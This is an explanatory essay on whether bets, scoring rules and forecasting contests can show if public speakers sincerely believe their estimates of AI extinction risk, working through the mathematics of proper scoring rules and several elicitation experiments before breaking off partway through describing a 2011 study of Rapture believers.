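# Can bets and scored predictions show what public speakers sincerely believe about AI risk?

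## What it would mean to show that a claim about AI danger is sincere

For more than a decade, researchers, company executives and writers have warned in public that artificial intelligence (AI) may one day kill most or all people. Many of them attach a probability to the warning, known in the field as p(doom). Others who know the technology well put the probability close to zero. Events will not settle the matter soon, and speakers on both sides often gain readers, donations, investors or legislators' attention by what they say. So apart from how dangerous AI is, we can ask whether a given speaker believes his or her own number. Economists and statisticians have devised several ways to reward honesty, including private bets, prediction markets (exchanges on which people trade contracts on future events) and scoring rules (formulas that pay a forecaster according to what happens).

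The sincerity of warnings about AI became a prominent question in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with him. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was unpersuaded. She told The Irish Times that there is also "the question of whether people believe what they say", and that for some the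 forecasts might be at least partly a marketing strategy.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who has long urged commentators to bet on their opinions, thinks he knows how to tell whether people who predict doom are sincere. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces his second prepaid bet, in which the person who expects survival pays first and gets the money back with a premium if the world has not ended by a set date. He says that people who expect doom would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy the final years if they took their view seriously, but that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

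### True, reasonable, held, and how strongly

We can ask whether Hubinger's statement is true, whether it is reasonable given his evidence, whether he believes it, and how strongly. Its truth is hard to settle, because humanity being alive and well in 2036 would not refute a claim of slightly more than 10%. Whether it is reasonable depends on arguments about AI, which one can assess without knowing anything about Hubinger. The last two questions are about his state of mind, and they need separate answers. Coxon's phrase "could kill us all" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 60%, so a person can sincerely assent to it and still leave the audience with a badly wrong idea of how worried he is.

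A test of sincerity can address only whether a speaker holds a claim and how strongly. Advocates of betting tend to claim more for it. Caplan's post *The Silence of the Bets* (2013) recommends bets both for discovering what people really think and for working out who is right, but his own practice mostly illustrates the second use. In *What a Bet Shows* he concedes that one bet shows little and relies instead on his record, then 14 wins out of 14, which he compares to a tennis ranking. Such a record is some evidence of good judgement, though a reader of the statistics blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* points out that nobody knows how many bets Caplan turned down. It is no evidence that his opponents were insincere. If anything, the losers meant what they said, and Caplan himself says that a person who bets and loses has more honour than people who only talk.

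Someone can doubt a claim about AI danger without doubting that the speaker believes it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* is scathing about the warnings, but it accuses industry leaders of sincere error, arguing that the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. On the other side of the debate, Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before the company existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. This is decent evidence that the worry did not begin as a sales pitch, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is, and it doesn't show what probability Amodei would privately give today.

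A statement can also be neither sincere nor a lie. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements that a speaker makes without caring whether they are true, and Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, applies the word to the laboratories' warnings. Unlike a liar, whose private opinion contradicts the public one, such a speaker may never have formed an opinion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe something milder. They suggest that among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment. Someone who adopts a number for that reason might defend it honestly without knowing how much they would bet on it.

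### The terms, by way of a weather forecast

Suppose a television weather forecaster privately thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. That 70% is her *credence*, and what she tells viewers is her *report*. The report is *sincere* if it matches her credence, even if her forecasting is poor. If her salary doesn't depend on what she says or whether it rains, the report is *cheap talk*. Her *stake* is what she stands to gain or lose depending on the outcome. *Resolution* is when and how the claim is judged true or false, for instance by checking at midnight whether the airport's rain gauge shows at least one millimetre.

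Suppose the station tries to reward accuracy by paying her a dollar for each percentage point she gave to whatever happens. If she honestly reports 70%, she expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = $58. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = $70, so the scheme pays her to exaggerate. A scheme is *incentive-compatible* if a person does best under it by reporting their credence truthfully. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula with this property, so her expected payment under one would be highest if she reported 70%. But even a proper rule covers only the payments within the scheme. If an umbrella manufacturer sponsors the programme and prefers forecasts of rain, the forecaster has an *outside reward*, which can outweigh the station's payment.

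Here the forecaster is replaced by a *speaker*, meaning a commentator, public intellectual, advocate or executive who makes public claims about AI danger, in either direction. Most such claims are cheap talk in the sense just given, and the first problem is how to resolve them. The Irish Times article that quotes Véliz turned "within the next decade" into a chance of more than 10% by 2030. That is a much stronger claim, and Hubinger could reject it without being insincere. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI stops people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg 2026) quotes him as including death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as the start of a major war, so a reader who remembers only the "20%" may have the wrong event in mind.

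Optimists' probabilities can also depend on what counts as doom. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator (not the computer scientist discussed above) who debated the podcast host Liron Shapira, puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In the same conversation, according to Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by then. Caplan's bet depends on whether biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. If its terms were extended to 2050, Narayanan's probability of doom would be at least 5%. The blog Strange Loop Canon argues more generally that people have "only opinions", not beliefs to bet on, unless they have a specific outcome in mind and some sense of the path to it.

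### Belief as readiness to bet

The idea that a bet can reveal a belief goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, that a degree of belief is a matter of how far a person is prepared to act on it. He noted that the traditional way to measure it is to propose a bet and see what odds the person will take. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this into a definition in 1937. Your probability of rain is the price at which you would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. De Finetti showed that such prices must obey the laws of probability if you are to avoid a certain loss. For example, someone who values a ticket on rain at 30 cents and a ticket on no rain at 80 cents will pay $1.10 for the pair, but will get back only $1 whether or not it rains, and so lose 10 cents.

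On this view Caplan's challenge is close to a tautology: a person who will not bet at 10% does not believe 10%. The trouble is that the price depends on more than the belief. Let *p* be the credence, *a* the worth to the bettor of an extra dollar if the event happens, and *b* its worth if the event does not happen. For a small stake, the highest price she will pay for a $1 ticket is

*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

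When *a* and *b* are equal, *q* equals *p* and de Finetti is right. But a homeowner who thinks there is a 1% chance of fire, and would find money three times as useful after one, will pay 2.9 cents per dollar of cover. An observer who inferred her belief from that price would overstate it almost threefold. Similarly, a speaker who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks money would be worth a tenth as much to him afterwards, will pay 1.1 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it happens. An observer cannot tell him from someone who believes 1.1% and finds money equally useful either way, because the price depends on both the buyer's belief and how useful money would be to him.

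*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) makes the related point, in financial terms, that people judge the risk and return of a single asset when they should look at the whole portfolio. An engineer whose savings are all in AI companies might sensibly bet on an AI slump that she thinks is unlikely, because the bet pays out when her shares do badly.

Whether someone accepts a bet also depends on their tastes. In a discussion at Econlib (2010), the commenter Zac Gochenour observed that many people would refuse even a one-dollar bet because betting does not interest them, while a comfortable professional who accepts a small bet mainly shows that he finds it fun. *You can't really bet on doom* remarks that someone who accepts a prepaid bet, taking cash today against repayment in some years, may simply be impatient or bad at saving.

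Ramsey himself thought the betting method was fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra pound means less to some people than to others, and because some people enjoy gambling while others dislike it. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek took the objection further in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). They imagine a monk who has credences, or views about how likely things are, but is not disposed to bet because he doesn't prefer any outcome over any other. If such a monk is possible, a credence cannot be a disposition to bet, and a bet is at most evidence of a credence.

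A symptom can still be useful evidence if we check for other causes, as a doctor asks whether a patient with a high temperature has been exercising. Caplan's better defence of betting is similar. He writes that the norm of betting spurs frivolous voices to silence themselves, which could be true even if no single bet measured anyone's credence to the nearest ten points. The public would then learn something about talk in general, but rather little about Hubinger.

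### Whether there is a number to find

All this assumes that the speaker has a credence, which Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases and no trusted theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting specialists. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports the same difficulty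 among insurers, who can price a risk only when they can quantify it.

Much of this criticism is about whether the numbers are reasonable, but even a guess can be sincere. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise an objection about sincerity. They note that the theory of proper scoring rules treats a true belief as a single value, whereas it tends to be a wide range. A forecaster with a range gets the best expected score by reporting its mean, but what people intuitively mean by her "true belief" may be nearer the median. If she takes three pictures of the future equally seriously, and they imply extinction risks of 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 10.4%. She could sincerely give either number in public.

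But if she does weight the three pictures equally, then under the usual theory her credence is 10.4%, the average of the probabilities of extinction in the three pictures. The 1% figure is the probability in the middle picture only. The theory is harder to apply to someone who cannot supply the weights.

Such a person can still name two prices. She might buy the one-dollar ticket at up to 2 cents, sell it at no less than 20, and decline to trade in between. Those prices imply a credence between 2% and 20%, subject to the distortions above. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on paired prices like these. Hubinger's ">10%" gives the lower end of such a range. Saying which of two estimates is more credible requires even less, and people who distrust the numbers readily do it. Véliz calls predictions guesses and says that "we are clueless", yet she also judges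 the specialist forecasters' low figures to be probably closer to an accurate prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust those forecasters over the AI experts, if they had to trust either. When the young forecaster Eli Goldfine argued that no reference class exists from which to form a prior on doom, Shapira replied in *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)* that one could say that about anything. His reply is too quick to defend his own figure of 50%, but it is a fair reminder that Goldfine does make some forecasts, since he expects superintelligence by 2032.

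So speakers usually have some belief to elicit, but insincerity is harder to catch when that belief is a wide range. A speaker whose honest range runs from 1% to 30% can tell donors 30% and investors 1%, and no payment scheme can show that he stated a number he doesn't hold. His incentives for choosing one end over the other therefore matter a good deal.

### Who speaks, and what they might gain

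Executives of AI companies are often suspected of insincerity because they may gain from either overstating or understating the danger. Overstating it may make the product look powerful and worth a great deal of investment, which is how Richard Seymour interprets the warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). It may also win rules that hold back competitors, as the investor Michael Burry alleges in Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. Understating the danger may reassure customers and help companies avoid regulation, and Coxon claims that many executives soften their language for the press while expressing fear in private. Formal documents are ambiguous too. Anthropic's share prospectus warns of existential risk, but such a disclosure can also protect a company against later lawsuits, as the Japanese writer Masayuki Hatta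 observes in a passage quoted in yomoyomo's *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* (2026).

Researchers inside the companies might overstate the danger to raise the standing of their own safety teams, or understate it to keep their jobs and shares. Advocates and safety organisations can attract donations and political attention by giving a high estimate of the risk, or seem respectable to officials who would dismiss a high estimate by giving a lower one. Authors and podcast hosts can attract an audience with alarm, or with calm when everyone else is alarmed. Academic critics can draw attention to the present-day harms they study by playing down extinction, though conceding some risk might get them a better hearing from the other camp. Founders and investors who dismiss the danger also have a financial interest. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he is not worried, runs an AI company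 that Alexander values at $3 billion. Véliz has a recent book, *Prophecy*, on the power that predictions give to those who make them, and it benefits if the public distrusts forecasts of doom.

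## Scoring rules: how a payment can make honesty the best answer

The weather forecaster who earned a dollar for each percentage point did best by claiming to be certain of rain. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, published the best-known remedy in 1950. Under his *quadratic rule*, which many forecasters call the Brier score, a forecaster loses money in proportion to the square of her error. If she reports a probability *r*, she receives

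*F* − *b*(1 − *r*)² if the event happens, and *F* − *br*² if it does not,

where *F* is a fixed fee and *b* is the scale of the scheme in dollars.

To see that the rule is proper, suppose that her credence is *p*. She expects to lose *b*(1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *br*² with probability 1 − *p*, so on average she loses

*b*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *b*(*r*² − 2*pr* + *p*) = *b*(*r* − *p*)² + *bp*(1 − *p*).

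Her report does not affect the term *bp*(1 − *p*), which depends only on what she believes. The other term is zero if she reports her credence and positive otherwise. She therefore maximizes her expected payment by reporting honestly, and reporting *r* when she believes *p* lowers her expected payment by *b*(*r* − *p*)². With *F* and *b* both at $100, the forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects $79 if she reports 70% and $70 if she reports 100%.

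### Small lies are cheap

Suppose a sponsor sets *F* and *b* at $1,000 and asks a speaker for the chance that AI causes some named catastrophe by 2035. Assume that people survive to settle the payment, since a later section covers catastrophes that no one survives. The speaker believes the chance is 5% but reports 25%. The gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so the exaggeration costs her $40 on average. An honest report of 5% would pay $997.50 if there is no catastrophe and $97.50 if there is one, which averages $952.50 if the chance is 5%, as she believes. A report of 25% would pay $937.50 or $437.50, which averages $912.50. She can report five times the risk she believes in and lose about 4% of her expected pay. Someone who believes 25% and reports 5% to calm investors also loses $40 on average.

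A sponsor can make lying more expensive by increasing the scale of the payment. At $1 million, the same lie costs $40,000, which may or may not exceed what the speaker gains from it elsewhere. But an observer can't tell from the payment whether she lied. If 2035 arrives without a catastrophe, everyone who said 25% gets $937.50 at the $1,000 scale, including those who believed 5%. The only evidence that she was sincere is that lying would have been a bad deal for her, and we can judge that only as well as we know her other interests.

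The squaring is a particular problem at low probabilities, where much of the argument about AI takes place. A speaker who believes 1% and says 0.1% is off by 0.009, and on the $1,000 scale he expects to lose 8 cents. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.1% chance to 8 million, so a listener deciding how much to spend on prevention would care a great deal which number the speaker believed. The sponsor would need a scale of about half a million dollars to make this lie cost $40.

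### The logarithmic rule

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a rule in 1952 that is much more sensitive to such differences. Under the *logarithmic rule* the forecaster receives *F* + *c* ln *r* if the event happens and *F* + *c* ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so both are deductions from the fee, and each tenfold cut in the probability she gave to what actually happened costs her another 2.3*c*. Reporting *r* when she believes *p* costs on average

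*c*[*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))],

which is again zero for an honest report and positive for any other. For a very small misreport it comes to roughly *c*(*r* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)). Because *p*(1 − *p*) is small when *p* is small, the same tiny shift costs about 25 times as much near 1% as it does near 50%.

To compare the two rules fairly, let *c* be $278, at which the exaggeration from 5% to 25% costs $40 under both.

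| Credence | Report | Average cost, quadratic rule | Average cost, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | $40 | $40 |
| 25% | 5% | $40 | $62 |
| 3% | 0.38% | $0.69 | $10 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.08 | $3.90 |
| 0.1% | 1% | $0.08 | $1.87 |
| 1% | 0% | $0.10 | unlimited |

The third row uses the median forecasts of AI experts and forecasting specialists from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Under a $1,000 quadratic rule, a person who privately agreed with the AI experts' median would have reduced their expected payment by 69 cents if they had reported the forecasting specialists' median instead.

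Under the logarithmic rule, understating a small risk costs more than overstating it by the same factor, because the penalty for understating it is large if the catastrophe happens. Someone who said 0.1% would then lose $639 more than someone who said 1%, whereas under the quadratic rule the difference would be $18. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the person who said 0.1% is only $2.50 better off under the logarithmic rule. A scored report of 0.1% is therefore weak evidence under the quadratic rule that the speaker doesn't secretly believe 1%, and stronger evidence under the logarithmic rule. Reporting zero, such as Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero" for doom by 2050, would be ruinous under the logarithmic rule for anyone who had the slightest doubt.

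This also makes the rule hard to use in practice, because nobody can pay an unlimited sum. A sponsor has to set a floor, for instance by refusing reports below 0.1%. Speakers who put the probability at 0.1%, 0.001% or zero will then give the same answer, and the sponsor cannot tell them apart.

Quadratic and logarithmic rules are two of infinitely many proper rules, and the choice between them can decide who looks like the better forecaster. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 70% and two people who forecast 90% and 51%. The quadratic rule gives the higher expected score to the person who said 51%, while the spherical rule, which is also proper, gives it to the person who said 90%. Both rules make honesty optimal, but they penalise errors differently, so a sceptic and a worrier who agree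 to use the Brier score, which is a quadratic rule, may be choosing a rule that favours one of them.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

The proof above assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment in dollars. Carvalho and Larson (2012) explain in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* that a strictly proper rule guarantees honesty only if utility rises in a straight line with the score. Suppose an extra dollar is worth *u* to her if the event happens and *v* if it does not. If she raises her report, *r*, slightly under the quadratic rule, her payment rises in proportion to 1 − *r* if the event happens and falls in proportion to *r* if it doesn't. She should stop raising it where *pu*(1 − *r*) equals (1 − *p*)*vr*. Solving for *r* gives the last section's formula for a bettor's highest price, with *u* and *v* in place of *a* and *b*. The logarithmic rule gives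 the same formula. A scoring rule is more convenient than a bet because nobody has to find an opponent or negotiate odds, but her report still reflects both her belief and how useful money would be to her in each outcome.

Risk aversion can distort her report because the scheme pays her less in one outcome than in the other. On the $1,000 scale, an honest 5% leaves her with $97.50 if the event happens, which is when an extra dollar would be worth most to her. She can insure herself against that outcome by reporting a higher number. If this money were all she had, and its value to her rose with its square root, so that $400 was only twice as good as $100, she would do best to report about 10.5%. In general, risk-averse people move their reports towards 50%, which makes sceptics sound more worried than they are and confident pessimists sound less worried than they are.

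This effect would hardly matter at $1,000 to a speaker with a good income. But a sponsor who wants to deter small lies needs a scale of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and at that scale most people are risk-averse. The sponsor therefore can't make the stakes large enough to deter small lies and also small enough to keep risk attitudes from affecting the answers.

Hedging distorts reports through the same formula, but smaller stakes do not remove the distortion. Suppose an executive has most of his wealth in shares of an AI company. A sponsor asks him how likely it is that an AI disaster will shut the industry down by 2030, and he believes the chance is 10%. A shutdown would make his shares worthless. If an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to him, his best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, even if only a few dollars are at stake, because his shareholding fixes the ratio of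 *u* to *v*. An investor who has bet against AI shares would be rich after the same shutdown. If an extra dollar would then be worth half as much to her, her best report is about 5%, so she would sound less alarmed than the executive even though both believe the chance is 10%.

Some outcomes can change what money buys, regardless of what the forecaster owns. Money would buy less in a collapsed economy and nothing after extinction. In the case of extinction, *u* is zero, so the best report is zero whatever the speaker believes. Prepaid bets are meant to avoid this problem.

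If the sponsor knew *u* and *v*, he could use the formula to recover the credence, but he usually doesn't. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) cites a 1995 result by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit an event's probability from a person who has a stake in it unless the sponsor knows her utility function completely. Hossain and Okui think this may not matter much in a laboratory, where students seldom have a stake in an event such as the colour of a ball. But nearly every prominent speaker on AI seems to have a stake in what happens with it.

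Honesty is harder to reward when experts forecast more than once. Ban (2017), in *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions*, studies a scheme in which each expert earns the amount by which her forecast improves on the public's current one. An expert who will speak twice can mislead a rival with her first forecast, then earn money by correcting the error. For a yes-or-no event under the logarithmic rule, Ban finds that early honesty is optimal only if one of the experts already knows everything the other knows. There is an exception when all the experts' information follows a joint normal distribution with known variances, as in some models of share prices. Speakers who revise their p(doom) in public every few months, and watch one another's revisions, would have the same incentive to mislead if a sponsor paid them this way, so only their last forecasts could be trusted.

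### Paying in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui found a neat way to deal with risk aversion, which they published in 2013 as *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The sponsor offers one fixed prize. The forecaster reports *r*, and after the outcome the sponsor works out her squared error, as in the quadratic rule. He then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays her the prize if her squared error is below it. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not. Seen from beforehand, it is

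1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

By the same algebra as before, her chance of winning the prize is highest when *r* equals *p*. Since she can end up with only two amounts of money, it doesn't matter how her utility curves between them. Risk-averse and risk-seeking people both want the highest chance of the prize. The rule also works for some people who violate the usual axioms of rational choice, as long as they prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

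Hossain and Okui tested the binarized rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students saw the colours of 100 balls in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a certain colour. They did this once for pay under the quadratic rule and once for pay under the binarized rule. Their reports were closer to the true chance under the binarized rule.

The lottery corrects only for attitudes to risk. If the prize would be worth twice as much to our executive after a shutdown, he still does best to report 18% when he believes 10%. The lottery also doesn't make lying more expensive. With a $1,000 prize, the speaker who believes 5% and says 25% lowers her chance of winning by four percentage points, an expected loss of $40, the same as before.

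### What people did when they saw how the rule paid

By the late 2010s, many economists regarded the binarized rule as the best method available. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked whether people are honest under it because of the payments or in spite of them. They recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and the screen stated the chance of red, such as three in ten. Each student then reported the chance that the urn was red, with $8 as the prize. An honest student who understood the task only had to repeat the number on the screen. The researchersَ showed students the chance because an experimenter can identify a false report only if the true belief is already known.

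All the students read that giving their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the prize. In one version of the experiment, a slider also showed the exact chance of winning with each urn for every possible report. A second version added a calculator for working out the overall chance of winning. A third replaced the figures with a short verbal description of the lottery, and a fourth gave neither the figures nor the description.

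| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy paid best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students gave false reports about twice as often when they could see exactly what honesty paid. Only 15% of those who saw the figures were truthful in all ten rounds, against 50% of those who did not. False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, too far to be slips of the mouse, and among students who saw the figures they tended to be shifted towards 50%. In another version, students started without figures but learned after each round what chance their report had earned them. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% in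 the last two rounds.

The most likely explanation is that the display showed students they could improve their chance of winning in the worse case while barely lowering their overall chance. When the stated chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A student who dislikes the bad outcome can report 70% instead, which gives 91% and 51%. He gains 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and loses 5 if it is red, and his overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. One participant wrote that he mostly reported 50–50 because it gave him a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn it was. Students who were more averse to risk on a separate test did not lie more, so risk aversion, the problem Hossain and Okui set out to fix, is not the whole explanation. When Danz and colleagues let 162 people choose directly among the pairs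 of lotteries, without mentioning beliefs, most still failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

The temptation to insure is stronger for a person who is nearly certain. Suppose a speaker thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance but reports 11%. If the catastrophe happens, his chance of the prize rises from 2% to 21%; if it doesn't, his chance falls from 99.99% to 98.79%. A reader would think him eleven times as worried as he is. Danz and colleagues used no stated chance below 20%, so we can only guess how often people would do this at 1%, but they found a stronger pull to the centre at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

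Danz and colleagues also tested how the figures affected students' opinions about themselves, which partly answers the objection that students repeating a number from a screen tell us little about people with real opinions. The students competed at adding numbers and then reported their chance of having come first in a group of four. Without the figures, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women of equal performance did, as in an earlier study of the same game. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, later confirmed the pull to the centre, though it reanalysed the original data and did not repeat the experiment.

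Paying people can still help. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which proper rules outperformed improper ones, which in turn outperformed no payment. The advantage may depend on the setting. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared methods online and report that complex incentives did not always yield better data than simply asking.

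Hiding the payment figures, the obvious fix, is hardly an option with people who speak publicly about AI risk. A student may take an experimenter's word that honesty pays, but an executive or advocate with money at stake would read the terms, and so would their lawyers.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, with larger differences in payment between the answers. For example, a speaker could choose between $1,000 if the catastrophe happens and a ticket with a 5% chance of $1,000. If money is equally useful to him whether or not the catastrophe happens, he should choose the first option only if he believes the catastrophe is more than 5% likely. If he believes it is 1% likely but wants to seem worried, choosing that option would cost him $40 on average, whereas saying 6% under the quadratic rule would cost him $2.50. His choice would show only whether he puts the probability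 above or below 5%, but many speakers could not honestly give a more precise answer.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Few sponsors pay forecasters according to their scores. Ranking the forecasters and giving the winner a prize is simpler and makes better publicity. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster". Such a contest is not proper, even if the ranking uses a proper rule, because contestants try to finish with the highest score rather than maximize their expected score.

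Suppose two people compete for a prize by forecasting a single question, whether an AI catastrophe will happen. One believes the probability is 2% and the other 5%. If both answer honestly, the more worried one wins only if the catastrophe happens, so by her own estimate she has a 5% chance of the prize. If she says 1% instead, she wins if it doesn't happen, which she thinks is 95% likely. The contest therefore gives her an incentive to understate her belief.

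With many contestants, a person can also gain by giving an alarming forecast. If 200 people have undercut one another until they all forecast zero, and the organisers break ties at random, each has a 0.5% chance of winning. A contestant who believes the risk is 1% can double her chance by forecasting anything above zero, since she alone will have the best score if the catastrophe happens. Her chance is the same whether she says 2% or 60%. Anyone who hopes to be remembered as the only person who predicted the catastrophe is in much the same position.

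People do act on such incentives. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast the American college basketball tournament. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The forecasts he submitted therefore weren't quite what he believed about the games.

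Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can avoid the problem if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, whereas a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do her just as well as the truth. Their solution is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. With *n* contestants and a proper rule whose scores lie between 0 and 1, each contestant's chance of the prize is

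1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to one. She can't affect the others' scores, so she does best by maximising her own expected score, which under a proper rule means being honest. If the organisers divided her score by the total instead of using subtraction, her chance would depend on a total that varies with the outcome, and she would gain by leaning towards the less likely outcome.

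Suppose two contestants put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 25%, and the quadratic rule scores their answers. Their chances of winning the prize are 53% and 47% if there is no catastrophe, and 33% and 67% if there is one. A contestant who believes 5% and says so expects to win 52% of the time. If she copies her rival's 25%, she expects to win 50% of the time, so honesty gives her a small advantage. That advantage shrinks as the field grows, because a lie lowers her chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)²/*n*, where *p* is the probability she believes, *r* is the one she reports and *n* is the number of contestants. In a field of 200 with a $1,000 prize, saying 25% instead of 5% lowers her expected winnings by 20 cents.

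The lottery is also poor at finding the best forecaster. In the example, if the true chance is 5%, the person who said 5% beats the one who was off by a factor of five only 52% of the time. For one event and two contestants, and under mild technical conditions, Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest can do better if it makes honesty the best strategy and always favours the more accurate forecaster.

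With many questions, they propose holding a separate lottery on each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as their number grows. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) improves the guarantee, so that the number of questions needed to find a nearly best forecaster grows in proportion to the number of contestants rather than its square. If our two contestants differed in the same way on every question, the better one would still need about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize. Adding up their Brier scores would give the same chance with about twenty questions if both stayed honest, but that simpler contest gives them a reason not to.

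Questions about AI fit these conditions badly. Contestants must believe that learning the answer to one question would tell them nothing about the others, but anyone who learned that AI had caused a major disaster by 2028 would revise most of her other forecasts about AI. Extinction is a single question, and there is no set of 1,700 similar ones. The method also needs scores with upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic rule and gives forecasts of 0.1% and 1% almost the same score. The proof also assumes that contestants care only about winning, but an author may prefer to come second with a forecast that sells her book.

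## Experiments that paid people to reveal what they believed

Danz and colleagues could recognise a false report because they had shown each student the true chance. An experimenter can't check a person's own opinion about the end of the world that way, and so has to find a choice that believers and pretenders would make differently. In May 2011 four economists had a rare opportunity to offer such a choice. Harold Camping, an elderly Christian radio host in California, had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May, and said there was "no longer any question" about the date. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer five months of chaos until God destroyed creation on 21 October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars spreading the message and put up 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

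If he was right, money would be useless after 21 May, both to people in heaven and to people left behind, so a scoring rule that paid out after that date would not work, just as it would not work for extinction. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by varying the date of payment. Someone who expects money to become worthless within two weeks should want it now and turn down even a large sum that comes later.

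### Five dollars today or more in four weeks

On 8 and 15 May the researchers set up a table outside the hall in Alameda where Camping led a Bible study. On 14 May they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return and judge the world, but they believe nobody can know the date, so their answers would show how much money people with similar religious views wanted just for waiting. The researchers gave each participant $5 in cash and donated $3 to the participant's organisation.

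Each participant then got a sheet showing 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. She circled every amount that she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. If she preferred the $5 to all of them, she circled a box that said so. The smallest amount she circled was her *cutoff*. A researcher flipped one or more coins to decide whether her choices would count. If they did, the researcher drew a ball from a bag. If she had circled the amount on the ball, she received a cheque for it that she could not cash for four weeks. Otherwise she received a $5 cheque that she could cash immediately.

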